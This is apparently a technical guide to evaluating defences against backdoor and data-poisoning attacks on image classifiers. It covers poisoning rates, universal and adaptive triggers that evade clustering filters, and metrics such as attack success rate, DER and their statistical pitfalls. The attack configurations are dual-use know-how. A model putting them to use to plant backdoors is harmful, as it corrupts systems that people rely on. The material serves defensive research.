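Dirty-label attacks have no such cap, but the number of classes affects how much of the target class is poisoned. Suppose the classes are equal in size and the attacker relabels images from other classes as the target class. If r is the poisoning rate and K the number of classes, the poisoned share of the images labelled as the target class is rK/(1 + rK). The table gives this share for the common rate of 5%.

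| Dataset | Classes | One class as a share of the data | Images poisoned at 5% | Poisoned share of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 2,500 | 33% |
| ImageNet subset | 30 | 3.3% | 1,947 | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1% | 2,500 | 83% |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 1% | 6,470 | 83% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 0.1% | about 64,000 | 98% |

Poisoning 5% of ImageNet-1K would increase the target class to about 50 times its normal size, and anyone who counted the images per label would notice. A fixed rate of 5% therefore does not give equally realistic attacks on different datasets.

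It can also determine whether a defence works. Activation Clustering is a filter that splits each class into two groups according to how the network represents the images. In Qi and colleagues' configuration, it discards a group only if that group makes up less than 35% of the class. At a 5% poisoning rate, the poisoned group is just small enough to be discarded on CIFAR-10 but far too large on the 30-class subset, so the filter would fail on the subset even if resolution made no difference.

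Low poisoning rates can also make poisoned images harder for a defence to find. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates the 1% of training images with the lowest loss. Qi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, a rate of 0.3%. Of the roughly 500 images it isolated, about 21 were poisoned in the patch attack and about 2 in the blended attack. Both attacks worked well without a defence, with ASRs of 99.9% and 89.0% respectively. A high rate makes the attack reliable but may also make the poison easy to find.

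Each main attack should therefore run at two or more rates, including the lowest at which the undefended ASR is still high.

### Backdoors that reach every class

Most attacks have one target class. Schneider and colleagues asked whether an attacker could choose any of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes at test time. In their simple version, which used an unrelated random patch for each class, 2,000 poisoned images produced an ASR of only 0.1%, averaged over all target classes. Reaching 100% required 8,000 poisoned images.

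Their universal backdoor instead gives similar triggers to classes that an existing network represents similarly, so that learning one class's trigger helps with the others. The visible version is a black-and-white grid that covers 3.8% of the image. Its ASR was 80.1% with the same 2,000 images (0.16% of the data) and 95.5% with 5,000. The 2,000 images amount to only two per class, so no class grows noticeably.

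Schneider and colleagues confirmed that poisoning some classes makes the attack more effective on others. They poisoned a single image in each of 100 classes and varied the amount of poison in the other 900. As that amount rose, the ASR for the 100 classes went from almost zero to more than 70%. Carefully checking the images of one sensitive class would therefore not protect it. A defence that searches for one unusual class would also be unlikely to find one, since the attack treats all classes alike.

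A second version blended large coloured blocks into the whole picture, and its ASR with 2,000 images was only 0.4%. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, replaced the blocks with faint noise computed separately for each class and reached 72.0% with the same number of images. At their standard setting, the noise changes a pixel value by about 8 on the 0–255 scale, compared with about 28 for the blocks. The fainter trigger worked far better, which again suggests that a trigger's pattern matters more than its visibility.

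Lin and colleagues report a higher ASR in their abstract, "up to 91.3%" at poisoning rates as low as 0.16%. But the 91.3% seems to come from their defence experiments, which used a rate of 0.62%. Fine-tuning lowered the ASR in those experiments by 5.8 points to 85.5%, which implies 91.3% before the defence. The figure to cite for 0.16% is 72.0% on a ResNet-18, or 79.4% on the larger ResNet-50.

The clean-model baseline is particularly important for this attack because Lin and colleagues compute the noise so that it already misleads a ResNet-18 trained on clean ImageNet data. Some of the ASR might therefore appear without any poisoning, and no method of cleaning the training data could remove that part. On a Vision Transformer, poisoning seems to cause much of the ASR, which was 5.1% at a poisoning rate of 0.16% and 75.4% at 0.62%.

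### Which attacks to include

The settings below have all worked at 224×224 and can serve as starting points. They come from different networks and training recipes, so each needs a new training run without the defence.

| Attack | Published setting | Classes | Poisoning rate | Undefended ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 32×32 logo | 30 | 5% | 90.5% |
| Blended | random noise mixed in at 10% | 30 | 5% | 95.6% |
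| WaNet | 224×224 grid, strength 1, noise mode off | 30 | 5% | 96.2% |
| Checkerboard | clean-label, strength 16/255 | 100 | 0.4% | 83.8% |
| Universal patch | visible grid on 3.8% of the image | 1,000 | 0.39% | 95.5% |

The patch, the blended noise and Checkerboard make a good set if the budget allows only three attacks, because they cover local and whole-image triggers, and wrong and correct labels. WaNet adds a trigger that moves pixels instead of overlaying a pattern, but it takes more tuning. Qi and colleagues found that even on CIFAR-10 it needed a poisoning rate of 2% when the attacker controlled only the data, compared with 0.3% for patches and blending. The universal attack makes most sense on ImageNet-1K, where a single-target attack at a typical rate would swamp the target class with poisoned images.

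The older label-consistent attack is still useful for comparison with published work. However, it can do very badly on large images even without a defence, so its undefended ASR should appear beside every defended score.

### Attackers who know the defence

All of these attacks are designed without regard to the defence. An adaptive attack targets the signal that a particular defence relies on. Abad and colleagues write that defences are "almost never" tested against adaptive attacks. That may be too strong, since two of the training methods in this literature were published with such tests, though on CIFAR-10.

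Qi and colleagues provide a rare example at 224×224. They studied filters that train a network on the suspect data, examine its internal representation of each image, and discard images that form a separate cluster within their class. Ordinary attacks usually produce such a cluster because the network relies on the trigger and largely ignores the rest of the image. Their adaptive attacks make the network rely on both the trigger and the rest of the image, so the representations of poisoned and clean images mix.

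On Imagenette, a filter called SPECTRE removed every poisoned image from ordinary blended and patch attacks but none from the adaptive versions. The adaptive versions had a lower undefended ASR, which fell from 93.1% to 60.8% for blending and from 98.3% to 85.7% for patches. Ranking the four attacks by undefended ASR alone would put the adaptive ones last, although only they got past SPECTRE.

Two other filters, Activation Clustering and the similar SCAn, removed almost all the poison from an ordinary patch attack on CIFAR-10 but none from either ordinary attack on Imagenette. Qi and colleagues used standard settings, so tuning might have helped. Still, an evaluator should run the ordinary attacks first, because an adaptive attack reveals little about a defence that already fails against ordinary ones.

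Adaptive attacks can fail too, and a failed one makes a defence look stronger than it is. Huang and colleagues designed a trigger to defeat their own method, which first trains the network without labels. The trigger was meant to keep poisoned images in a separate cluster during that stage. The ASR was 99.7% without the defence and about 1% with it. They suggest that the trigger, which was optimised on one trained network, lost its effect when the defender trained another. If so, the attack worked as an ordinary backdoor but didn't keep the poisoned images in a separate cluster, and the result is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attack that did.

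An evaluator using an adaptive attack therefore has to measure both the undefended ASR and the signal that the attack is supposed to hide. For a filter that looks for clusters, the evaluator checks whether poisoned and clean images overlap in the feature space of the network that the defender trains. For Anti-Backdoor Learning, the evaluator checks whether the loss on poisoned images still falls unusually fast.

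## Computing clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two evaluators can get different values of clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR) for the same model. A difference between two models in these metrics may come from the number of classes, a small test set or random variation in training rather than from the defence.

### Definitions

Let f be the trained model, t the target class and G the function that adds the trigger. Each test image x has a true class y. The evaluator computes three rates:

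- Clean accuracy is the share of all test images for which f(x) = y.
- Attack success rate is the share of test images with y ≠ t for which f(G(x)) = t.
- Robust accuracy is the share of test images with y ≠ t for which f(G(x)) = y.

The first two follow Huang and colleagues. ASR leaves out images of the target class because a model with no backdoor would assign them to that class anyway. If the target is "bird", labelling a triggered photograph of a bird as "bird" doesn't show that the attack worked. Counting such images would raise the ASR of a model with no backdoor by roughly its accuracy divided by the number of classes. That is 9.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 94% accuracy, 2.7 points on the 30-class ImageNet subset at 81%, and 0.07 points on ImageNet-1K at 70%. The same defence would therefore look worse on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet-1K.

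In *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) also report robust accuracy and note that the sum of robust accuracy and ASR can't exceed 1. Any remainder is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to neither their true class nor the attacker's target class. If the model now classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a yield sign instead of a speed limit sign, the ASR falls even though the car still doesn't stop.

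Across their four datasets, this remainder was smallest on CIFAR-10, followed by GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which is the order of their class counts. Wu and colleagues conclude that the right label is harder to restore when there are more classes. Ordinary errors probably explain part of the pattern. The same network, trained normally on clean data, reached 94% on CIFAR-10, 71% on CIFAR-100 and 58% on Tiny ImageNet, and a model that misclassifies 42% of clean images will misclassify many triggered ones too. Ordinary errors don't explain the result on GTSRB, where the network reached 98% but the remainder was still larger than on CIFAR-10. An evaluator can separate the two effects by comparing robust accuracy with clean accuracy on the same non-target images, since the trigger does little harm if the two are about equal.

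Overall accuracy can also hide the loss of a single class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) argues that papers on repairing models should check whether performance survived in each part of the task, and the same applies to robust training. The target class is most at risk because dirty-label poisoned images carry its label. If a filter removes every image with that label, the model never predicts the class, so the ASR is zero and robust accuracy on the other classes stays high. CA falls by at most 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 points on ImageNet-1K, where the drop would go unnoticed. The evaluator should therefore report accuracy on the target class separately. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, which is enough to detect a lost class but not a small decline.

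### The ASR of a model with no backdoor

Even a model with no backdoor will assign some triggered images to the target class by mistake. If it guesses uniformly among K classes, its ASR is 1/K. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes. If the trigger has no effect and errors fall evenly on the wrong classes, a model with accuracy a has an ASR of

(1 − a) / (K − 1).

| Dataset | Classes | ASR from uniform guessing | Example CA | ASR with evenly distributed errors |
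|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 94% | 0.67% |
| ImageNet subset | 30 | 3.3% | 81% | 0.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1% | 70% | 0.30% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 0.1% | 70% | 0.03% |

An ASR of 5% is half the guessing rate on CIFAR-10 and 50 times the guessing rate on ImageNet-1K. The guessing rate is also a lenient baseline for an accurate model, because an ASR of 10% on CIFAR-10 is far higher than such a model's ordinary errors would explain.

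One failed attack allows a rough check of the formula. AdvDoor, which adds a computed noise pattern to the image, failed to implant a backdoor on ImageNet-1K in Abad and colleagues' runs without a defense. Its ASR was 0.00–0.07% across the four architectures, compared with the 0.02–0.04% that the formula gives.

It is safer to measure the floor than to calculate it, because real errors are spread less evenly across classes than the formula assumes. A model confuses deer with horses more often than with ships, so the floor depends on the target class. In a badly damaged model it can be much higher. Huang and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise to each training update. At the strongest setting, a model for the 30-class VGGFace2 subset had a CA of 6.6% and an ASR of 31.6%, nearly ten times the guessing rate. Some of that ASR may come from a surviving backdoor, but a damaged model can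 also favour a few classes for reasons unrelated to the attack.

### The four runs

For each attack, the evaluator trains four models, using clean or poisoned data, with or without the defence. The evaluator then tests all four on the same clean and triggered images, and each comparison below changes only one factor.

| Models compared | Difference in CA | Difference in ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data, without and with the defence | Cost of the defence when there is no attack | Effect of the defence on ordinary errors |
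| No defence, clean and poisoned data | Accuracy lost to the poison | Strength of the backdoor |
| Poisoned data, without and with the defence | Cost of the defence under attack | Reduction in the backdoor's success |
| With the defence, clean and poisoned data | Harm from the poison despite the defence | What remains of the backdoor |

The two clean-data runs serve every attack, so three attacks need eight runs per repeat, not twelve.

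Papers most often leave out the defended run on clean data. Abad and colleagues found that most do not discuss what a defence does when there is no backdoor, although a defender who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned has to accept any accuracy the defence loses even when the data is clean. In their own CIFAR-100 results, undefended models had an average CA of about 80% without an attack. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) matched that on clean data, but its CA fell as the poisoning rate rose, to 53% at a rate of 5% and 18% at 20%. CBD, another method that acts during training, had a CA of 44% on clean data and between 41% and 60% on poisoned data. A table with only one poisoning rate would not show that ABL lost accuracy only when the data was poisoned, whereas CBD lost it even on clean data.

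Some of ABL's decline came from the poison itself. An undefended DenseNet-121 lost about 9 points on the same dataset under the BadNets attack.

The baselines also need checking. In the ImageNet-1K results of Abad and colleagues, an undefended ResNet-18 had a CA of 57.7% when trained on clean data but 63.8–65.2% under the five attacks. Poisoning is unlikely to raise accuracy by more than six points, so the clean run probably trained for less time or went wrong in some other way. With 57.7% as the baseline, a defence that lowered accuracy could appear to have raised it.

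### Trying the trigger on a clean model

The undefended run on clean data also provides a baseline for the trigger's success rate on a clean model. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) show in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* how much this baseline can matter. Their attacker edits the weights of a finished model, which is outside the threat model of robust training, but their measurement method suits any attack. They compute a trigger that pushes images of one class towards another, then score the same triggered images on the backdoored model and on its clean counterpart. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10.

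| Network | Source and target class | ASR on the clean model | ASR on the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ship to truck | 33% | 93% |
| ResNet-18 | deer to horse | 64% | 90% |
| Vision Transformer | truck to car | 80% | 90% |
| Vision Transformer | car to truck | 91% | 95% |

Most of the trigger's success for ships depends on the backdoor, but for cars the trigger works almost as well without one (91%, compared with 95% with it). Eggen and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and give 95% confidence intervals of ±6 points for the rate without the backdoor and ±4 points for the rate with it, so the backdoor may add nothing for cars. The last column alone doesn't show this difference, and would suggest four strong backdoors.

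With a trigger like the one for cars, even a perfect defence against data poisoning would appear to fail. A defence could also appear to work without removing any of the backdoor's own contribution, if it lowered the ASR by making the model less sensitive to small perturbations in general. Subtracting the clean model's ASR, separately for defended and undefended training, helps avoid both errors.

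This check matters most when the attacker computes the trigger against a neural network. A small fixed patch rarely resembles any class, so its ASR on a clean model should be close to the ordinary error rate.

### Combined scores and collapsed models

Some papers combine the two metrics in a single number. The best known is the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) introduced and BackdoorBench adopted under the name "defense effectiveness rate". With all rates as fractions between 0 and 1, it is

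DER = [max(0, ASR₀ − ASR₁) − max(0, CA₀ − CA₁) + 1] / 2,

where the subscript 0 stands for the undefended model and 1 for the defended one, both trained on poisoned data. A defence that lowers ASR from 1 to 0 at no cost in accuracy scores 1. One that has no effect on either metric scores 0.5, and one that destroys a perfect model without reducing the ASR scores 0.

The trouble starts when a model collapses. Suppose CA falls from 70% to 0.1%, the guessing rate on ImageNet-1K, and ASR falls from 99% to 0 because the model now predicts some other class for every image. Then

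DER = (0.99 − 0.699 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.65.

The collapsed model is useless, but its DER is well above the 0.5 that applying no defence would score. It equals the DER of a defence that keeps all of the accuracy and lowers ASR from 99% to 70%. If the model had collapsed to the target class instead, its DER would have been 0.15.

The flaw is worse on harder datasets. A model can't lose more accuracy than it had, so the penalty for a collapse is small when the undefended model's CA was already low. On CIFAR-10, a fall in CA from 94% to 10% with the same drop in ASR gives a DER of 0.58, while a fall from 50% to 0.1% gives 0.75. A collapsed model with an ASR of zero scores higher than the undefended model whenever the undefended ASR was higher than the accuracy lost, which is usually the case on ImageNet-1K.

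Different combinations of CA and ASR can also produce the same DER. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports a DER of 98.06% on Tiny ImageNet. That could mean a 96-point drop in ASR with no loss of accuracy, or a 99-point drop with a loss of about 3 points. The paper also reports CA and ASR, which readers need to distinguish these cases. When a defence lowers both metrics, ranking by DER is the same as ranking by CA minus ASR, the criterion that Huang and colleagues used to tune two rival defences.

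A smaller problem is that, with the maximum terms, a rise in ASR counts as no change, on the grounds that it rarely happens. But in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the post-training defence Neural Cleanse raised WaNet's ASR on the ImageNet subset from 96.2% to 99.3%.

Wu and colleagues also propose the robust improvement rate (RIR), which replaces the fall in ASR with the gain in robust accuracy (RA):

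RIR = [max(0, RA₁ − RA₀) − max(0, CA₀ − CA₁) + 1] / 2.

This score correctly penalises the collapsed model. With an undefended ASR of 99%, robust accuracy starts at no more than 1%, and the collapse doesn't raise it. The RIR is 0.15, far below the 0.5 that an undefended model gets. Its weakness is that the highest possible score depends on the dataset. If the model classifies only 70% of clean images correctly, a perfect defence can raise robust accuracy from about 1% to about 70%, for an RIR of 0.85. A perfect defence of a more accurate CIFAR-10 model could score 0.97.

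Neither score can replace the separate metrics, so a paper that gives a combined score should also report CA, ASR and robust accuracy. It should leave collapsed models out of the ranking. Fewer than half of papers report CA, and without it readers can't check whether a model has collapsed.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. If a model classifies a share p of n test images correctly, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

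p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

For the ImageNet subset of Huang and colleagues, with 1,500 test images and an accuracy of 81%, the margin of error is ±2.0 points. For 50,000 images and an accuracy of 70%, it is ±0.4 points.

The formula is unreliable when the ASR is near zero. With no successes, it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the attack is certain never to work. The rule of three is better here. It puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 3/n after zero successes in n attempts. Leaving out the target class reduces the 1,500 images to 1,450, so a measured ASR of zero is compatible with a true ASR as high as about 0.2%.

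| Test set | Images | Example CA | Margin | Upper limit on ASR after zero successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 94% | ±0.5 points | 0.03% |
| Imagenette | 3,925 | 90% | ±0.9 points | 0.08% |
| ImageNet subset | 1,500 | 81% | ±2.0 points | 0.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5,000 | 70% | ±1.3 points | 0.06% |
| ImageNet-1K | 50,000 | 70% | ±0.4 points | 0.006% |

These margins affect how to read published tables. On the ImageNet subset, the defence of Huang and colleagues, which first trains the network without labels, had ASRs of 0.16% against the blended attack and 0.33% against WaNet, or roughly two and five images. Exact intervals for these counts run from about 0.02% to 0.5% and from about 0.1% to 0.8%, so the results don't show that WaNet is the harder attack. Both backdoors had almost disappeared, since the ASRs were above 95% without the defence.

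The same paper reports slightly higher CA with the defence than without it for two of the three attacks on this subset, by 0.8 and 1.1 points. Two independent samples of 1,500 images would give a margin of about 2.8 points for the difference. Testing both models on the same images, as evaluators normally do, allows a more precise comparison, because only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If b and c are the numbers of such images in each direction, the margin for a small difference is about

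1.96 · √(b + c) / n.

If the two models differed in this way on 10% of the images, the margin would be 1.6 points, still larger than either gain. The evidence supports the claim that there was no large loss of accuracy, but not that accuracy improved. An evaluator who saves every model's prediction for every test image can run this paired comparison later without rerunning the models.

### Variation between training runs

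Sampling error describes uncertainty about one trained model. Training again would produce a different model, because the starting weights, the order of the images and usually the choice of images to poison are random. A larger test set would not reduce this variation between runs. More training runs also would not make up for a small test set, because every model is tested on the same images.

Abad and colleagues measured the variation between runs by running each defence ten times on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and the BadNets attack at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. CA was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. A single run could therefore give a misleading ASR even when its CA is reliable.

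Undefended models can be much steadier. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) retrained models with four attacks on CIFAR-10, using five random seeds. For BadNets, blending and BppAttack, both CA and ASR varied by less than 0.5 points. The comparison suggests that defences introduce much of the instability, but doesn't prove it, because the second experiment used an easier dataset and a poisoning rate of 5%, ten times that of the first. Wu and colleagues found that the choice of images to poison matters more at a rate of 1% than at 10%, so an attack with few poisoned images may give erratic results even without a defence. Running the undefended baseline with the same seeds as the defence would show how much of the instability comes from the defence in a particular evaluation.

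A defence may be unstable because it catches enough of the poison in some runs and misses it in others. Suppose five runs have ASRs of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 95%. The mean is 19% and the standard deviation is 42 points, but none of the five models has an ASR close to 19%. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the mean with a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation, the interquartile range or the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For ASR, the individual values are more informative, and five or ten of them fit easily in a table or plot. The coefficient of variation is a poor choice when the ASR is close to zero, because a harmless change from 0.1% to 0.3% is large relative to the mean.

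The worst run is especially important because a defender usually trains one model and, not knowing the trigger, cannot measure its ASR and discard a bad result. If a defence fails in one run out of five, three runs will miss the failure about half the time, and ten runs about 11% of the time. Ten runs on ImageNet-1K exceed most budgets, but they are feasible on Imagenette or a 30-class subset, at least for the main attack.

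The clean-model floor also has to be measured over several training runs. For one pair of tissue types in a medical dataset, Eggen and colleagues' trigger had an ASR of 53% on clean ResNet-18 models, with a confidence interval of ±30 points over ten seeds, so a single clean model would have given a poor estimate of the trigger's effect without a backdoor.

### What a low ASR leaves open

ASR measures the success of one trigger, at one strength, aimed at one class. A defence that reduces ASR to the floor may still fail against another trigger.

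An ASR averaged over all source classes can also hide a backdoor that works on only one of them. Such source-specific attacks exist, and even one that succeeded on every image from its source class would have an overall ASR of only 11% with 10 classes, 3.4% with 30 and 0.1% with 1,000. On ImageNet-1K, random guessing would give the same 0.1%. Listing the ASR for each source class reveals the backdoor, although 50 test images per class give only a rough estimate.

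A low ASR may not last if the owner trains the model further. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) found that later training can bring backdoors back in models that defences had apparently repaired. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also found traces of backdoors in defended models with a low ASR, and *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that defences differ in how readily the backdoor returns. These papers mainly study repairing models that had already learned a backdoor. Robust training is meant to stop the model from learning one, but a low ASR alone cannot show whether it did so or only suppressed the response to the trigger.

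## Tracing the trade-off and choosing an operating point

Most defences have a setting that controls how aggressive they are, such as the number of images a filter discards or the amount of noise added during training. Turning it up usually lowers both attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy (CA). A table with one CA and one ASR per defence therefore shows only one operating point for each. If defence A has a CA of 90% and an ASR of 15%, and defence B has a CA of 80% and an ASR of 2%, B may be a better method, a worse one, or the same method with its setting turned up.

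### Plotting the curve

To see the trade-off, the evaluator runs the defence at a range of settings, from too weak to have much effect to strong enough to make the model useless. Each run is a point on a plot with ASR on the horizontal axis and CA on the vertical axis, so the best models are at the top left. The plot should also show the undefended baseline and the trigger's ASR on a clean model, which is the lowest ASR a defence can be expected to reach. Each attack should have a separate curve.

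One setting beats another if it is at least as good on both metrics and better on one. A defender has no reason to choose a beaten setting, so the evaluator discards it. The remaining settings form the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. The comparison includes the undefended model, because a defence that lowers CA without lowering ASR is worse than none. A gap smaller than the margin of error is not a good reason to discard a setting.

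With two such curves, the evaluator can compare the defences' ASRs at the same CA. If the curves cross, the better defence depends on how much accuracy the defender can give up.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

Huang and colleagues published detailed sweeps for two rival defences. One of them, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DPSGD), comes from privacy research and limits how much a network can learn from any single image. In ordinary training, the optimiser computes a gradient for each image, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss on that image. It then averages the gradients over a batch and takes a step. DPSGD shortens every gradient longer than a bound C to length C and adds random noise:

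w ← w − (η/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ].

Here w stands for the weights, η for the learning rate, B for the number of images in the batch and gᵢ for the gradient of image i. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σC. The backdoor defence relies on there being too few poisoned images to move the weights far once their gradients are clipped and partly masked by noise.

Huang and colleagues fixed C at 1 and varied σ. These are the results against the BadNets patch attack, in per cent.

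| Noise σ | CIFAR-10 CA | CIFAR-10 ASR | ImageNet subset CA | ImageNet subset ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.92 | 100 | 80.23 | 90.49 |
| 0 (clipping only) | 89.78 | 100 | 56.04 | 97.01 |
| 0.005 | 89.38 | 100 | 55.67 | 95.44 |
| 0.01 | 88.85 | 100 | 57.19 | 93.10 |
| 0.05 | 81.04 | 100 | 55.04 | 87.26 |
| 0.1 | 69.77 | 100 | 51.43 | 25.40 |
| 0.3 | 52.48 | 99.99 | 39.33 | 7.49 |
| 0.5 | 44.24 | 14.56 | 32.26 | 14.46 |
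| 0.7 | 40.37 | 21.23 | 29.06 | 21.46 |
| 1 | 35.16 | 32.27 | 23.70 | 31.30 |

Clipping alone lowered CA by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 24 points on the ImageNet subset, and it did not remove the backdoor on either. Some of that loss may come from changes to the network rather than from clipping. The experiments used the Opacus software library, which does not support batch normalisation, a standard part of ResNet-18, so its users normally have to replace those layers.

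On CIFAR-10, increasing the noise reduced CA long before it affected the backdoor. At σ = 0.3, the model had lost 42 points of CA and the attack still worked on almost every image. On the subset, the backdoor weakened at lower noise levels. Between σ = 0.05 and 0.1, ASR fell by 62 points while CA fell by less than 4. This trade-off looks favorable only if one ignores the 24 points of CA already lost to clipping.

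Discarding the beaten settings removes most of the table. On the subset, the undefended model beats the three weakest settings, and σ = 0.3 beats the three strongest, which are worse on both metrics. This leaves σ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the only real alternative to no defence is σ = 0.5, with a CA of 44%. σ = 0.3 also remains, but only because the attack failed on one of 9,000 triggered images.

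The curve also depends on the attack. Against the blended attack on the subset, adding more noise lowered CA from about 55% to 22%, but ASR stayed between 82% and 89% at every noise level.

### Fine-tuning and attention distillation

The other sweep covers neural attention distillation (NAD), a post-training defence that needs some clean images. Huang and colleagues gave it 5% of the training set.

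In NAD, the defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on the clean images, which weakens the backdoor. The defender then trains the original network on the same images, using the copy as a teacher and adding a penalty when the two networks' attention maps differ. These maps show where in an image a layer responds most strongly. A parameter β sets the weight of the penalty.

The table shows the results of the first stage alone against BadNets, in per cent, with the difference between CA and ASR in points.

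| Learning rate | CIFAR-10 CA | ASR | CA − ASR | ImageNet subset CA | ASR | CA − ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32.64 | 5.12 | 27.5 | 62.73 | 1.09 | 61.6 |
| 0.01 | 90.70 | 15.66 | 75.0 | 80.37 | 43.90 | 36.5 |
| 0.001 | 94.91 | 100 | −5.1 | 81.47 | 86.79 | −5.3 |

CA minus ASR is highest at a learning rate of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on the subset. An evaluator who tuned on CIFAR-10 and kept that rate would find an ASR of 44% on the larger images and might attribute it to the method, although the learning rate is partly responsible. Huang and colleagues used 0.01 on both datasets. The three rates are a factor of ten apart, so the best rate for the subset may lie between 0.01 and 0.1.

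*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 for another post-training defence. A rate of 0.1 badly damaged accuracy, 0.001 left the blended attack working, and 0.01 was the best compromise. Although 0.01 was the best rate for both defences, it may not be a safe default for high-resolution images because both results come from 32×32 images.

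The right value of β varied much more. Huang and colleagues searched from 500 to 5,000 on CIFAR-10, from 5,000 to 10,000 on the ImageNet subset, and from 10 to 70 on VGGFace2, where they used a different network. They tested only β = 5,000 on both CIFAR-10 and the subset, using ResNet-18 each time. Against BadNets, that value cut CA on CIFAR-10 to 20%. On the subset, CA stayed at 80%, but the value was too weak to bring ASR below 25%.

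Some of these curves are very uneven. Against WaNet on VGGFace2, CA was 27% at β = 50, 21% at 60 and 75% at 70. Huang and colleagues report one result per setting, with no measure of spread, so repeated runs are needed before anyone picks the best point on a curve like this.

### The CA-minus-ASR rule

Huang and colleagues say they chose the settings for their main comparison by looking for the highest CA minus ASR. The DPSGD result they report for BadNets on the subset doesn't follow that rule. They chose σ = 0.1, which gives 51.43 − 25.40 = 26.03, but σ = 0.3 gives 39.33 − 7.49 = 31.84.

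They may have made a mistake, or considered 39% accuracy too low to be useful. The second reason would be sensible, and it points to the rule's unstated assumption that one point of ASR is worth exactly one point of CA. Going from σ = 0.1 to 0.3 lowers CA by 12.10 points and ASR by 17.91 points. This is a good trade only if a one-point reduction in ASR is worth more than 0.68 points of CA.

A more general rule would maximise CA − w · ASR, with a weight w that reflects the application. Suppose a share q of the images the model sees in use carry the trigger, and a successful attack does c times as much harm as an ordinary error. Minimising the expected harm then gives

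w = qc / (1 − q).

If one image in a thousand carries the trigger, w = 1 means a successful attack is about a thousand times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. That ratio is probably too high for sorting holiday photographs and may be too low for reading stop signs. Defenders can rarely estimate q, but an evaluator can check whether the preferred setting changes when w is 0.5 or 2.

NAD's reported results against WaNet also depart from the rule. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports a β of 1,000, which scores 82.3, although 1,500 scores 84.5. On the subset, it reports a β of 9,000, which scores 43.8, although 10,000 scores 46.3. Since 10,000 was the largest value tried, the search should have included larger values. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.1 without distillation scored 58.8 on the subset, with a CA of 59.11% and an ASR of 0.34%. By the paper's own rule, its table therefore understates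 NAD's performance against WaNet on large images.

The rule also selects a setting when every candidate scores below the undefended model. For DPSGD against the blended attack on the subset, it selects clipping without noise, which scores 55.12 − 84.17 = −29.05, while the undefended model scores 82.07 − 95.57 = −13.50. Including the undefended model among the candidates would have revealed this. Like the defence effectiveness rating (DER), the rule can also rank a collapsed model with an ASR of zero above an undefended one.

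### Tuning with knowledge of the attack

A more basic objection is that a real defender cannot compute CA minus ASR, because measuring ASR requires the trigger. Huang and colleagues tuned DPSGD and NAD separately for each attack, so their results are the best that a defender with access to the trigger could get from the settings they tried. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) likewise tuned four rival methods to perform best against the attacks it tested. This tuning favors the rivals, so a new method that beats them with fixed settings has passed a harder test. But when authors tune their own method this way, its results look better than a real defender could expect.

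In the DPSGD sweep on CIFAR-10, the rule gives σ = 0.3 for the blended attack and WaNet, and σ = 0.5 for BadNets. A defender who had chosen σ for the blended attack but faced BadNets would have had an ASR of 99.99%, compared with 14.56% at σ = 0.5.

If the evaluator picks the best of nine settings on the test images and reports its score on those same images, some of the apparent advantage will be luck. Choosing the setting on one half of the test set and reporting the score on the other half avoids this, but increases the margin of error.

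Results tuned on ASR can still show that a defense fails. Even a defender with full knowledge of the blended attack could not have brought ASR on the subset below 82% with any of the nine noise levels, so a defender without that knowledge has little reason to try them. A paper that includes such results should label them as a best case.

### Choosing a setting without the trigger

The simplest alternative is to use each method's default settings, which need no tuning and stay the same whether or not the data is poisoned. *Trap and Replace* (2022), which introduced another training-time defence, argues that this is the reasonable approach because the defender doesn't know whether there has been an attack. However, most defaults were set on small images and can fit larger ones badly, as NAD's β shows. Abad and colleagues, who used defaults throughout, concede that this probably made several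 defences look weaker than they are.

Default settings may also be tuned to the standard attacks, since authors usually see how their method performs against those attacks long before they settle on its defaults. One way to support a default is to show that it works across many attacks. The best detection threshold for *BaDExpert* (2023), a defence that looks for triggered images when the model is in use, varies from one attacked model to another. But with one fixed threshold on CIFAR-10, ASR stayed below 20% for all the attacks tested and CA fell by no more than 5%.

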